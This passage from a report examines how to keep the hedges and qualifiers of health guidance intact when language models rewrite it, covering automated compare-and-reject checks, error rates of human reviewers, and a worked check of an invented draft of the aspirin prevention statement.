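*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model change only the hedging in a sentence, given a target level of confidence and a list of hedges. If the target came from a review's GRADE rating and the hedges came from Cochrane's standard sentences, the same prompt could restore the source's hedge. The paper takes its target from the model's confidence, so this use is untested.

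### Rejecting rewrites that change the source

A checking system would compare a model's draft with the source and reject the draft if a qualifier had changed. The model would then try again, and if it reached a set limit on attempts, the text would go to a person. Belem and colleagues propose something similar for certainty, and Jones and colleagues do so for clinical guidelines, but neither team built its system.

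In an early test, Belem and colleagues' model judge missed 10 of 200 altered sentences and wrongly flagged 13 of 100 unchanged ones. These error rates give a rough idea of what checking could achieve. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts overstate the certainty of their source, 20 understate it and 60 leave it unchanged. The judge would accept about 52 of the unchanged drafts and 2 of the altered ones, so altered drafts would make up about 4% of those accepted, instead of 40% without checking.

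That estimate is optimistic because the models in the test changed the certainty deliberately, and accidental changes are often subtler. A system that requests new drafts until one passes will also tend to select drafts with errors the judge can't detect, such as a dropped age limit.

The chance of rejecting a draft also rises with the number of qualifiers. If a model keeps each of ten qualifiers 95% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all ten in only about 60% of drafts (0.95^10). Repairing the qualifier that was lost or changed therefore makes more sense than discarding the whole draft.

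*UR²-MLLM* (2026) used a similar check when preparing training data from X-ray reports. A model added hedges to sentences from the reports, and a program then looked for at least one of 12 approved expressions, such as "may", "likely" or "suggestive of". If the program found none, it asked the model again. If that failed, it inserted "may" by rule, and it excluded any sentence that still did not pass.

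This shows that such a loop is practical, but the program checked only that a hedge was present. It would accept "likely pneumonia" in place of "possible pneumonia" and reject "suggesting pneumonia" because that verb form was not on its list. No published test appears to have measured how many of a health text's original qualifiers a compare-and-reject system preserves.

### What human reviewers catch

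Any such system eventually relies on people, who also miss errors. On average, each pharmacist in the injectable medicines study flagged 60% of the omissions that at least one of the three found, but only 37% of the changes in meaning. Some of the items that a pharmacist did not flag may have been false alarms or matters of opinion, but an agency that relied on one reviewer would probably still miss many altered qualifiers.

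Reviewers change hedges when they edit a model's work. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared medical notes that AI drafted from recorded appointments with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections that had no hedges gained at least one, and 3,135 that had hedges lost them all. The most common swap replaced "likely" with "possibly".

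This suggests that the clinicians often found the drafts too confident, but they weren't necessarily restoring what someone had said. They had been at the appointment and could add their own judgment, and some may have hedged for legal protection. Someone who checks a paraphrase of official advice has the narrower job of keeping the panel's judgment without adding their own.

### A procedure for the aspirin statement

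The steps below combine these findings. No one has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | For the aspirin statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the qualifiers | Record the ages, the 10% threshold, the bleeding exception and the rest before anyone sees a draft | None directly |
| 2. Lock or quote the critical ones | Fix the wording of the ages, the threshold, the exception and "start" | Indirect: labels helped in Kwon's synthetic notes |
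| 3. Rewrite | Tell the model which qualifiers to keep, and to keep the same certainty | Partial: certainty prompts reduced distortion in scientific sentences |
| 4. Compare one by one | Give each qualifier its own verdict, then look for additions | Partial: people validated a judge for certainty, but not for conditions |
| 5. Send failures to a person | Have two people who know the guidance review them | Partial: a Cochrane trial matched published summaries for comprehension after expert checks, but did not count qualifiers |

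To lock a qualifier, someone writes an approved plain version, such as "at least a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years". A program replaces the original phrase with a code, the model rewrites the text around the code, and the program inserts the approved version. The program can detect if the code is missing from the draft without understanding the text. Locking doesn't protect the words around the code, so a model could keep the threshold but still change "decide with your clinician" to "take aspirin".

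Suppose an agency skips the locking and gets this draft, which is invented:

> If you are 40 to 59 and have at least a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, talk with your clinician about whether to take low-dose aspirin. It can slightly lower your risk of a first heart attack or stroke. If you are 60 or older, do not take low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke.

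The draft reads well, and it keeps the ages, the threshold, the dose, the limit to a first heart attack or stroke, and the strength of both recommendations. It changes the other five qualifiers on the list.

| Source | Draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "not at increased risk for bleeding" | Nothing | Lost. Restore it |
| "initiate" | "take" | Broadened. People who already take aspirin might stop, so change it to "start taking" |
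| "small" net benefit | "slightly lower your risk" | Altered. The panel called the benefit small after subtracting the harms. Send it to a person |
| "moderate certainty" | "can" | Unclear. "Can" may not convey any doubt. Send it to a person |
| "associated with" | "can lower" | Stronger, but randomized trials support it. Record the change and accept it |

A program that searched for "bleeding" and "start" would catch the first two but would probably miss the change to "small", because "slightly" looks like a reasonable synonym. A person has to notice that the draft describes the fall in risk and leaves out the harms.

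After reviewers correct the leaflet, someone should repeat the comparison, because a correction can introduce a new error. If the agency later wants a text message or poster version, it should compare it with the USPSTF statement rather than the approved leaflet. Otherwise, each small change that reviewers accepted becomes part of the standard for the next rewrite.
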